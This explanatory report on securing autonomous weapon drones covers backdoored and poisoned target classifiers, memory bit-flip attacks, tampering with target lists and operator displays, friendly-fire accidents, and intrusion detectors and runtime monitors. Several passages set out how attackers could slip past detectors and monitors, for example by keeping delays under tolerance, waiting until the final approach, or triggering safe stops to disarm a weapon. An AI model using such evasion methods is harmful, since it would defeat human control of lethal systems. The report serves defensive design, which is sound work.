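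A signature proves who approved a model but does not prove that its training was clean. If developers sign a poisoned model, the drone will accept it as genuine. Anyone who steals the private key or breaks into the signing computer can also make the drone accept other models. The signature should also cover the list of label names, the settings files and the version number. Without a version number, an intruder could reinstall an old model with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

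### Checking the weights and code in use

The drone can verify the signatures every time it starts. This should catch a model file that someone replaced in the depot, unless the intruder can also change the checking program. It won't detect changes made after the drone has loaded the weights into memory.

To catch changes made in memory, the drone has to repeat the comparison while it flies, when the changed bits can still be found. Roy and colleagues say that tampering in memory leaves no forensic traces, which is fair only once the computer has been switched off.

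Periodic checks of the model's weights can miss a brief attack. If a drone attacks after three consistent frames at 30 frames per second, an intruder needs to falsify the labels for only a tenth of a second, which can easily happen between checks made every ten seconds. It is better to check the weights after the model has produced its labels and before the drone is allowed to fire. This adds a delay, but it means each decision to fire is checked. The check also has to cover the library's code, or it will miss a changed instruction like the one in the NVIDIA library.

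Designers can also store a few pictures on the drone along with their correct results. From time to time, the drone runs the pictures through the classifier and compares its answers with the stored results. This catches a collapse in accuracy whatever its cause, because it tests the weights and the library together. If the check compares only labels, it will usually miss a backdoor, since the stored pictures do not contain the trigger. Comparing exact scores would probably be more sensitive, because a changed weight can shift a score slightly without changing the label.

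Error-correcting memory prevents some of the damage. It stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one changed bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the card that Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested in 2025, switching it on stopped their attack, but it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

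Error correction is no longer enough to stop these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can change up to 500 times as many bits as the best earlier attack on graphics processors. With error correction on, one card had an error it could not repair about once an hour, and each such error made the processor unusable until someone reset it. The researchers could also still take control of the computer. Error correction is still worth having on a drone because it turns many silent changes into processor crashes. A crash in flight is a failure, but it is less likely than a false label to cause an unintended engagement.

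### Retraining from trusted data

If developers find or suspect poisoning, they can train a new model from scratch using only data they trust. This removes backdoors that came from the old data or weights. But they need to know which data to trust, and an undetected attacker may have contributed to the trusted set too.

Training a model from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers may prefer to keep the old model and retrain only part of it. *BadNets* also tested this, by taking a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retraining its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained model was 74.9 per cent accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than a model without a backdoor that was retrained the same way. When the old trigger appeared, accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, so the backdoor had weakened but survived. Strengthening the neurons that respond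 to the trigger before handing the model over could lower that figure to 45.1 per cent, though it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs somewhat.

Inspecting the new model for backdoors may help, though Li and colleagues report that their single-bit backdoor withstood existing defences of that kind. Retraining also does not fix a flaw in the library or the memory chip, because the new weights will run on the same software and hardware. The developers need to know how the intruder changed the label before they can tell whether a new model will solve the problem.

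Musser and colleagues expect that organisations that cannot fully repair a model will often keep using it and try to limit the risk. For a drone, that could mean restricting where commanders may send it or requiring an operator to approve each attack. Both measures may be sensible, but neither would remove the backdoor.

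## Tracing a break-in to target selection and the operator's screen

Even if the drone's classifier correctly labels a bus "bus", the drone could still attack the passengers if an intruder added "bus" to the list of permitted targets. That list is one of several settings that an intruder could edit without altering the model or the camera images. If an operator has to approve each attack, the intruder can also change what the operator sees.

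### The rules between a label and an attack

Before the drone attacks an object, its software has to settle five things:

| Decision | Data it depends on | What an intruder could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object a target? | Confidence threshold, permitted types | Lower the threshold or add a type | A separate program that refuses values outside the limits approved in testing |
| May the drone attack here and now? | Permitted area, start and end times | Move the area or extend the time | A signed mission file, plus a position and clock that the mission software cannot alter |
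| Is it friendly or protected? | Friend-or-foe replies, positions of friendly troops, protected sites | Delete a friendly unit or block its replies | Authenticated data, and no attack if the data is missing or old |
| Which target comes first? | Priority order | Waste the warhead on a minor target | Ranking only objects that have passed every other check |
| What have other drones reported? | Messages between drones | Forge a sighting | Authenticated messages that can cancel an attack but never permit one |

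The confidence threshold is easier to protect than the permitted area. Few missions need a different threshold, so developers can build a minimum of 80 per cent into the separate program. The ground station can then raise the threshold above that minimum but not lower it below. The permitted area changes with every mission, so developers cannot build it in. Signing the mission file does not help if the intruder controls the ground station that signs it. One remedy is to have a second person enter the area on a separate computer and to block the launch if the two versions differ.

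Friend-or-foe data is harder to interpret. An identification system sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft or vehicle replies. A properly encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence could mean an enemy, a broken transmitter, a missing code or an intruder who is blocking the reply. The drone can't spare everything that stays silent, because it would then never attack an enemy. But it can hold fire whenever its own identification equipment is not working, and require other evidence before treating a silent object as hostile.

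Drones that exchange messages can raise each other's confidence in a target without any new evidence. Suppose two drones each classify an object as a tank with 67 per cent confidence, and a rule adds five percentage points whenever the other drone reports a tank there. The first drone's report raises the second to 72, the second's report raises the first to 72, and after five messages one of them has reached 82 and may attack. Vignard gives a harmless example of such a loop. Two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a textbook that normally cost under $40 was on sale for over $23 million. An intruder could start a loop between drones with one forged sighting. Counting each original observation only once prevents the loop.

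### What a lower threshold does

Suppose that the drones in a campaign pass 1,000 objects, of which 10 are intended targets. An intruder then lowers the confidence threshold. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of any classifier that looks for something rare:

| | Approved threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Intended targets selected | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other objects selected | about 1 of 990 | about 30 of 990 |
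| Share of selections that are correct | 8 ÷ 9, or about 89% | 10 ÷ 40, or 25% |

The classifier gives each object the same score in both cases, so testing the model would reveal nothing. The results get much worse because the other objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1. The lower threshold selects an extra 3 per cent of those objects, which adds 29 mistakes, and finds only two more targets.

A reviewer should ask what share of the selected objects were intended targets, because two common measures of performance would not reveal the damage. Overall accuracy, which also counts the objects the drones correctly leave alone, falls only from 99.7 to 97 per cent, and the share of intended targets found rises from 80 to 100 per cent.

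A small drone with one warhead usually attacks the first object that qualifies as a target. If the objects appear in random order, the break-in raises the chance that it attacks the wrong one from one in nine to three in four. The break-in would have less effect on a weapon that could detect all the objects at once and attack the highest-scoring ones first, at least until it ran out of clear targets.

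The mix of objects matters as much as the threshold. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, describes this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. With that ratio and the error rates in the table, only about 17 per cent of selections would be correct at the approved threshold, and under 1 per cent at the lowered one.

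This shows that a threshold is only safe for the surroundings in which developers tested it, though it is not an estimate of Patriot's own error rate. An intruder could leave the threshold unchanged and move the permitted area from an empty stretch of front line to a busy town. The drones would then encounter many more objects for each real target, and the share of wrong selections would rise.

### Altering the guidance instead of flying the aircraft

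Paul Scharre, who had a leading role in the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous systems, argued in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* in 2015 that to turn a remotely piloted aircraft against its owners, an attacker has to replicate its controls. As autonomy increases, however, the attacker only needs to alter the "higher-level command guidance" and the weapon carries out the rest. Scharre also thought that a software flaw might ground a modern fighter jet, but that an enemy would struggle to take control of it with a pilot in the cockpit.

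Hijacking a remotely piloted aircraft takes continuous work. The hijacker needs a radio link that lasts the whole flight, a usable picture from the camera, and enough skill to fly the aircraft, find a target and aim. The real crew will probably notice they have lost control. With an autonomous drone, an intruder could change the permitted area before launch and then do nothing more. The drone would navigate, search, recognise tanks and steer into one as usual, but in an area where the tanks belong to its own side.

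A hijacker who flies the drone manually has more freedom, however, because they can attack anything they can see. An intruder who changes the guidance can only use abilities the drone already has. If its model has learned only three labels and "hospital" isn't one of them, adding "hospital" to the permitted list has no effect. Scharre's argument was general reasoning in a short article, without an experiment, but it is hard to dispute for mission settings because owners use the same settings to direct the weapon.

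The harm altered guidance can do depends on the weapon's physical limits. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares three weapons that attack enemy radars using the same sensor and targeting software. The first is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes and needs a known or likely target. The second can search a wide area for over two and a half hours but carries only one warhead. The third is a hypothetical reusable drone that carries several missiles and might stay up for 8 to 24 hours. If the software began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the short-flight missile would rarely find a wrong target, the single-warhead weapon could hit one, and the drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

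Scharre was writing about failures in general, but the comparison is even more useful for break-ins. An intruder can delete a time limit from a file but can't add fuel or missiles. A reviewer should work out how much damage the weapon could do without any of its software limits, because only the physical limits are certain to remain.

### False information on the operator's screen

Scharre also argues that people have some natural resistance to hacking. Soldiers who hear a radio order to attack their own side may dismiss it as an enemy trick, and they may recognise the coordinates of their own base as an error. This helps only if they have enough information to see that something is wrong. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that people who supervise an automated system learn about its status through a "machine intermediary", typically a computer. GAO's testers showed that intruders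 can take over such computers and change what operators see.

An intruder could label a bus "tank" on the operator's screen, or remove the symbol that marks a friendly unit next to a real tank. An attack would be harder to notice if the intruder left a genuine picture of an enemy tank on the screen but sent the drone the coordinates of something else. The operator could examine the picture carefully and correctly approve a strike on the tank, and the drone would strike the other object.

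In each case the operator's approval helps the attacker. It satisfies the requirement for human approval, which was supposed to prevent wrong engagements, and it leaves a record that a person authorised the strike. Investigators may then blame the operator and never look for an intruder.

Lowering the threshold also affects a drone that needs an operator's approval. In the earlier example, the operator would have 40 objects to review instead of 9, and most of them would now be misidentified. If the operator has an hour to review them all, the time for each falls from nearly seven minutes to 90 seconds.

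To prevent the target from being swapped between the operator's screen and the drone, the operator's approval could include the picture, position and time shown on the screen. The drone would compare these with its own target and hold fire if they did not match. If the drone's camera software supplies a false picture, the operator needs a source that does not pass through the drone, such as another aircraft's camera or a radio call to troops nearby.

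### The Patriot accidents

The best evidence of how operators act on wrong information comes from two accidents in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The inquiries traced both accidents to faults, settings and human decisions rather than hacking, so they show how people respond to wrong outputs but not how easily an intruder could produce them.

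The first victim was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

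The battery asked the aircraft for identification and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. (The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew made the decision to fire.)

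The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

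The computer applied its criteria as written, and people had approved them. An intruder could create the same situation on another weapon by broadening its criteria, and the operators would see an ordinary symbol for a hostile missile.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the Patriot launchers on standby so they could take a second look before anyone fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. According to Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a study of the accidents, an officer at battalion level then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

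Accounts of what the operators believed differ slightly. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military concluded operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley thinks the crew fired at the false track and didn't know for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, because the interceptor found the jet with its own sensor. Either way, agreement among several groups of operators did not protect the pilot.

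The order to get ready was dangerous only because of a setting the officer did not know about or had forgotten. An intruder who secretly changed a weapon's operating mode could give a routine command the same effect. The operator's screen should therefore show what a command will do before the operator confirms it, using mode information directly from the launcher.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control and changes to the software, displays and training. The automation had worked well against ballistic missiles, its main targets. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight clear successes and one probable one.

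Hawley is more pessimistic about adding human control. In his experience, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automated, and people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then reacting correctly within a minute. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's output, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when operators met unfamiliar situations.

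Crews can also trust a system too little. Hawley points out that a crew questioning everything may be too slow against a mass attack. After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, which in Hawley's view effectively took them out of the fight. An enemy might need only one convincing false target to provoke a similar restriction and so disable a weapon.

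### Missing data and implausible data

A more recent accident involved missing information. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet as or after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

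The data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the friend-or-foe equipment had a history of faults. Investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that both were working. An operator needs to know whether "unknown" means that an aircraft did not reply or that the equipment could not send a query. If the screen uses the same symbol for both, an intruder could make a friendly aircraft look suspicious just by switching the equipment off.

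People do sometimes reject a computer's warnings. Scharre's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system showed five American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellite sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

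Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not depend on the screen. The Patriot crews, however, were expecting missiles, and the Gettysburg was operating where Houthi forces had repeatedly attacked Navy ships, so a false missile was believable. Accident inquiries examine only failures, so they cannot show how often operators catch mistakes. But a competent intruder would presumably choose a false target that fits what the operators already expect, which is the kind they are least likely to catch by common sense.

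### Targeting aids that fire nothing

The same deception can begin in software that has no connection to a weapon. Vignard uses the term "autonomy at rest" for systems such as decision aids for military staff. One example is Project Maven, an American programme that uses computer vision to pick out objects of interest in photographs and video. Vignard warns that attackers could manipulate such aids in the same ways they could manipulate an autonomous weapon.

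Suppose software searches drone video and gives analysts a list of possible tanks. An intruder can fill the list with mistakes by lowering the software's detection threshold, or put a bus on it by editing a single entry. If an analyst accepts that entry, a pilot may receive its coordinates and drop an ordinary guided bomb. The bomb's own security would not help, because it would protect false coordinates from tampering just as it protects genuine ones.

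A targeting aid may also serve many units, so one false entry could appear on several maps. Staff who compare the maps might take the match as confirmation. Each entry should therefore show which sensor produced it and when, and link to an authenticated copy of the original image. Analysts could then see, for example, that three reports all came from one video. They would still need time to check, and they would have less time for each entry if the list grew from 9 entries to 40.

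A pilot or weapons officer can sometimes catch the mistake at the end of this chain. Scharre recounts an attack in Serbia on 17 April 1999. An American crew launched a remotely guided weapon at coordinates that their operations centre had supplied for a mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew could do this because the camera showed them the target independently of the information that had produced the coordinates.

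## Detecting a compromise during a mission and stopping safely

The weapons officer over Serbia noticed the mistake and called off the attack. A drone with no link to an operator has to do both by itself. Engineers divide fault management into steps. The machine, or someone watching it, must detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, contain the damage, and then recover or stop.

Methods built for random faults assume that the fault does not react to them, but an attacker can:

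| Step | Random fault | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A failing sensor often gives readings that freeze, jump or drift | Sends plausible readings, or does nothing until the final approach |
| Diagnose | Logs and self-tests often point to the broken part | Edits the logs, or makes a sound part look broken |
| Contain | Switching off the part usually ends the problem | May have reached other parts already, or may want that part switched off |
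| Recover or stop | A restart or a spare often restores normal operation | Gets back in through the same flaw after the restart |

If a check fails during an approach, the drone should hold fire immediately and leave the diagnosis for later, because people on a bus it might fire on are in the same danger whether a sensor has broken or an intruder has altered its data.

### Three computers with the same flaw

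Redundancy, which means having several components do the same job, is a common protection against random faults. Suppose three computers on the drone each work out whether a target is inside the permitted area, and the majority decides. If each computer gives a wrong answer on one mission in 100, independently of the others, then

chance of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two computers can fail, and the second covers all three failing. The result is about 3 missions in 10,000, compared with 100 in 10,000 for a single computer.

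If all three run the same exploitable software, however, one attack can corrupt them all and make them agree on the wrong answer. An attacker who succeeds on one mission in 1,000 adds about 10 wrong majorities per 10,000 missions, more than three times as many as random failures cause. Installing two more copies would make the random failures rarer but would not prevent the 10 caused by the attacker.

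Developers can make this common-cause failure less likely by having separate teams write different software for each computer. This is expensive, and the versions may still share a library or a supplier. Vignard describes a similar trade-off across weapon systems, where shared code spreads flaws but varied code makes it harder for the systems to work together.

An attacker who controls only one of the three computers can still do some damage by making it disagree with the others, which can get the voting system to switch it off. If the attacker then corrupts a second computer, the remaining two disagree and there is no majority. The drone should then hold fire.

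Redundancy can also hide the early signs of an attack, because a machine running on two of its three computers may look healthy. Santoso and Finn, in *A Data-Driven Cyber-Physical System Using Deep-Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this problem on a ground robot designed to keep working despite faults. They reported that a trained neural network could detect false data with high accuracy and few false alarms.

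### Detecting an attack on a ground robot

In a man-in-the-middle attack, an intruder gets between two parties exchanging data and can read or replace what they send. Santoso and Finn (2023), in *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, carried out such an attack on a research copy of a small US Army robot. The copy ran the first version of the Robot Operating System, free software that does not encrypt its messages and does little to check them.

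An operator drove the robot over Wi-Fi while a second computer recorded 33 values, including speed, motor temperature and battery voltage, ten times a second. About five minutes into a ten-minute recording, the researchers replaced the driving commands with unrelated data from another part of the robot, and the robot no longer followed its operator's commands.

Santoso and Finn turned short stretches of the recording into small pictures, with one row for each value, and trained an image classifier to tell normal operation from an attack. They used half of the data for training and the other half for testing. To reduce momentary errors, one version raised an alarm only after three "attack" results in a row. On single samples, the results were:

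| Method | Attack samples detected | False alarms on normal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 3.6% |
| Neural network, three results in a row | 100% | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine (an older learning method) | 100% | 15.5% |
| Bag-of-features (an older image-recognition method) | 94% | 5% |

When the network judged stretches of five or ten samples and still needed three results in a row, it raised no false alarms. Three stretches of ten samples take three seconds.

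The University of South Australia (2023) announced that the algorithm could "shut down" an attack in seconds and was 99 per cent successful in preventing one. In the paper, 99 per cent is the network's accuracy, meaning the share of all samples it classified correctly. The experiment measured how well the network recognised an attack in recorded data and did not test whether the algorithm could stop one.

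The test was also fairly easy. It used the same attack as the training data, and any operator would have noticed that attack. All the attack data came from the second half of the recording, when the battery was lower, so the network may have learned partly to tell late samples from early ones. A ten-minute recording without an attack would help rule this out.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the test was small. Half of a five-minute period of normal driving contains only 150 stretches of ten samples. Even if these were independent and none raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2 per cent.

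The experiment is still useful because it used a real machine. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot security, lists it among defences, several of which researchers have tried only in simulation. Santoso and Finn planned to test drones next and expected them to be harder because they move faster and in more complex ways.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an attacker compromises one mission in 1,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of compromised missions but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 missions, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 compromised ones and raise 1,998 false alarms on the other 99,900.

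share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,998) ≈ 4.7%

About 20 alarms are false for every real one, because uncompromised missions vastly outnumber compromised ones. Operators who investigate that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them, as the crew in GAO's review ignored a warning light that was always red.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often attacks succeed. If an attacker compromised one mission in ten, 85 per cent of alarms would be real. Commanders rarely know this rate, but they can often tell when it has gone up, for instance after the enemy captures an intact drone. They should then take the same alarm much more seriously.

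A second detector also helps. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, then when both raise an alarm, the alarm will be real about 71 per cent of the time. Two detectors that react to the same harmless vibration would help much less.

Even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate per mission is hard to achieve. Santoso and Finn's 1.6 per cent applies to individual decisions, and a detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in a ten-minute mission. About 96 of those would be false alarms. Many would probably come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate incidents. But if the errors were independent, keeping the rate per mission down to 2 per cent would require no more than about one false alarm in 300,000 decisions.

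### Attackers who imitate normal behaviour

A less conspicuous attacker might try to stay within whatever variation the detector accepts as normal. Furrer (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a detector for a data connection that links computers inside many military machines. Messages on this connection follow a strict timetable, so the detector looks for departures from it. It uses a method called cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until they become significant. A simple version would be:

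new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + delay − tolerance)

Suppose the tolerance is one millisecond and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. If an intruder makes every message three milliseconds late, each message adds 2 to the total and the fifth sets off the alarm. If every message is only one millisecond late, the total stays at zero and the alarm never goes off.

That might not matter, though. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves two centimetres in a millisecond, which is too little to affect which vehicle it hits. Developers can therefore choose tolerances so that a delay too small to detect is also too small to cause harm. If the drone needs a wider tolerance during sharp turns, it should use it only then, because otherwise an attacker could exploit it for the whole flight.

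This approach does not work for changes that are harmful no matter how small they are. Adding just "bus" to the list of permitted targets is enough to kill people, yet it may not delay any messages. The drone needs the signature checks described earlier to catch it.

Malicious code can also avoid detection by waiting. If it does nothing for the first 99 minutes of a 100-minute flight, a behaviour detector has nothing to find until the last minute. A drone that attacks after three consistent frames can commit to a target in a tenth of a second. The ground-robot detector received one sample every tenth of a second, so the version that checked single samples would have had only about one chance to raise the alarm in that time. The version that needed three results in a row would have taken about three times as long. An alarm could still be useful if the drone can break off during its final approach.

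### Finding the cause

Diagnosing a fault can take far more time than a weapon has, even when nobody is trying to hide the cause. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light showing this. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. Operators took eight minutes to discover the first problem and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the second, and some of the corrections they made in the meantime were wrong.

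The control room had some 2,000 alarms, but the operators could not tell which indicators to trust. An intruder could create the same uncertainty by falsifying a few readings, including those on an operator's screen.

Restarting a drone's computer from a protected copy of its software can help identify the cause of a malfunction. A random memory error should disappear, while a broken part will usually cause the same trouble again. But an intruder who gets back in may behave normally for a while, so the absence of trouble after a restart is weak evidence that the drone is safe. Restarting in flight is practical only if another computer can keep the drone in the air.

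### Containing an intruder without crashing the machine

Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, tried to automate the response to an attack on a real military ground vehicle. They argue that such vehicles need this ability because a covert mission or a poor network may rule out the radio link that a security team would need to monitor the vehicle remotely.

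Containing a compromise can also cause harm. For example, a small light on a vehicle that blinks oddly might be secretly transmitting data to someone outside. Shutting down the computer that controls the light would end the leak, but it could also disable other parts of the vehicle and cause a crash.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives rewards for good results. They first trained the program on a very simple simulated vehicle with a brake, a generator and a high-voltage system, each of which could be on or off. Random events switched one of these to the wrong state, and the program had to switch it back. It also had to learn to do nothing when nothing was wrong. A harder version added other data that the program had to correct, including the vehicle's heading.

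In the simple simulation, 1,000 practice runs with one learning method took a minute or two, about as long as a single run in the vehicle's more realistic simulator. The researchers tried the trained programs in the realistic simulator, then transferred them to the real vehicle and concluded that the approach was viable.

Madsen and colleagues assumed that something else had already detected the attack, which is a large assumption given the alarm figures above. They also simulated attacks as random events, so the program learned to correct something close to a random fault. A real opponent might watch how the program responds and then provoke a harmful response.

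A weapon would also need a different goal. The program's task was to get the vehicle safely to a certain place on time, which makes sense for evacuating casualties. On an armed drone, the same goal could lead the program to continue an attack with compromised software.

### A monitor with a few fixed limits

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system while it works and can limit or stop it. On the tank-hunting drone, it could be a small computer with its own clock and position sensors. The drone's wiring would allow the warhead to arm only while the monitor was sending a permission signal, so a monitor crash would prevent the attack.

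This monitor needs only a few rules, which could include withholding permission outside the mission area, after the mission's end time, or when the separate position sensors disagree. It does not use the classifier, so corrupting the classifier's weights cannot change the monitor's output. Its program could also be short enough for engineers to prove correct, as the HACMS team did with the most critical software on its aircraft.

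A drone with a range of 20 kilometres can reach about 1,260 square kilometres. If the monitor permits attacks only within an area of two square kilometres, an intruder who controls the rest of the software can still choose what to attack there but cannot make the drone attack a town outside it. Commanders can reduce the danger further by choosing an area with few civilians, whereas they cannot easily reduce the danger from an unknown flaw in a model.

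The monitor cannot detect that the classifier has labelled a bus "tank". A rule requiring 80 per cent confidence would catch some ordinary errors, but an intruder in the classifier's program could make it report 99 per cent. Limits on place and time are more reliable because the monitor can measure both itself, although false satellite signals may still distort its position readings.

Scharre describes a similar limit in an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases. The system automatically creates a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The system tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator may notice something that its automatic rule does not cover.

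Furrer contrasts fixed rules with monitors that learn normal behaviour and can detect problems nobody anticipated. He considers intervention the riskiest part of monitoring, because an automatic decision then acts directly on the physical world. He also warns that a monitor adds hardware and software that someone can attack. A sensible design would let only the fixed rules block the warhead permanently. A learned detector could trigger a brief hold or a second check, which would do little harm if the alarm were false.

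Designers also have to decide who can allow a weapon to attack again after a stop. The Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide distinguishes the person with authority over an unmanned system from its controller, which may be a person or software. The person with authority can withdraw the controller's authorisation or transfer it to another controller. After a suspected break-in, that person should decide whether the weapon may attack again, because otherwise the suspect software could clear the alarm itself.

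### Choosing how to stop

The drone could respond to an alarm in several ways, and an enemy might benefit from triggering any of them:

| Response | Main advantage | What could go wrong | What an enemy could gain by triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the engagement | Works quickly, whatever the cause | A real target escapes | Time, if the enemy can keep triggering it |
| Ask the operator | Adds information from outside the drone | There may be no link, or the screen may be false | A radio transmission that reveals the drone's position |
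| Return | Saves the drone and the evidence on it | A compromised weapon flies towards its own side, or to a false home position | An abandoned mission |
| Disable the weapon | Keeps an intruder from using the warhead | A false alarm wastes the weapon | A harmless drone, perhaps one to capture |

The right choice depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be real. If one alarm in 21 is real, the drone will interrupt 20 sound missions for each compromised one. A response is then worthwhile only if

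harm prevented on one compromised mission > 20 × cost of interrupting one sound mission

Holding fire for a few seconds has little downside and easily meets this condition when lives are at risk, but permanently disabling the weapon may not meet it. If a second independent detector also raises an alarm, the multiplier falls from 20 to about 0.4, and a drastic response becomes much easier to justify.

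No response is safe in every situation. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, describes robots that respond to a lost link by holding position, returning home or making a "safe stop". Stopping on stairs can make the robot fall. An attacker could trigger such a stop by feeding the robot's laser sensor a false obstacle, and the robot would fall in less than half a second. The survey recommends matching the response to what the robot is doing.

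Stopping a weapon that protects people from incoming missiles may be more dangerous than letting it continue. A drone searching for tanks can usually let a target go. It may also have a useful reduced mode, in which it disables the warhead but keeps flying to collect video. Furrer gives the civilian example of a car that limits its speed to 80 kilometres per hour after its anti-skid system fails.

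An enemy who knows what triggers a safe stop may be able to disarm the drone without breaking into it. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) mentions a drone framework that switches to a secure mode when it detects a violation of a security rule. This protects against attacks that overload the drone's software. But if the secure mode blocks all strikes by the drone and a burst of radio traffic is enough to trigger it, an enemy could prevent strikes by continuing to transmit.

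A detector with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would disarm about two drones in every 100 by accident, but an enemy with the right transmitter might be able to trigger it deliberately and disarm them all. Designers can make such an attack harder by requiring evidence from inside the drone before permanently disabling the weapon. A model file that fails its signature check would qualify, because anyone who can alter that file is already a serious threat. Interference that an enemy can cause from outside, such as radio noise, should lead only to a temporary hold.

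An enemy who keeps up the interference can still prolong that hold until the battery runs out. Commanders may have to accept this. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that can't attack has failed, but it has not caused an unintended engagement.

### Relying on an operator to stop the weapon

Scharre argued in 2016 that a person is valuable as a fail-safe mainly for limiting damage after the first mistake. Operators did not prevent the two Patriot accidents described earlier, but they stopped the system from firing again once they understood what had happened. Scharre thinks a Patriot without human supervision could have shot down far more friendly aircraft, because the circumstances that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred.

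Some evidence supports this. The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft. But nobody can observe what an unsupervised Patriot would have done, and human control did not prevent the second accident 11 days after the first.

How much damage an operator can prevent depends on the weapon's rate of fire. Suppose a launcher carries 12 missiles and, after a compromise, fires one at a wrong target every ten seconds. If the operator stops it after 30 seconds, it will have fired about three missiles. After two minutes, it will have fired all 12. A drone with a single warhead can attack only once, so the operator must notice the problem before that attack. Afterwards, people can only stop launching more drones.

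Scharre also points out that people differ, so thousands of operators are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, while identical weapons can easily share one. Developers seek the same advantage when they put different software on redundant computers. Operators lose much of this advantage if they all rely on the same false display.

People also need time to understand a problem that a machine hands over to them. In 2009, the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft was still flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings. They then misunderstood other instruments and made several errors that stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. If a drone refers a problem to its operator seconds before an attack, it should hold fire until the operator responds.

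The loss of communications is a harder problem for Scharre's argument. Vignard asks whether operators could still recall or shut down a weapon they cannot contact. If the weapon relies on an ordinary stop command, an enemy who jams the link prevents the operator from ending the attack. The alternative is to give the weapon permission for a short period and require the operator to renew it. If the enemy jams the link, the permission expires and the weapon becomes safe, but this also gives the enemy an easy way to disarm it.

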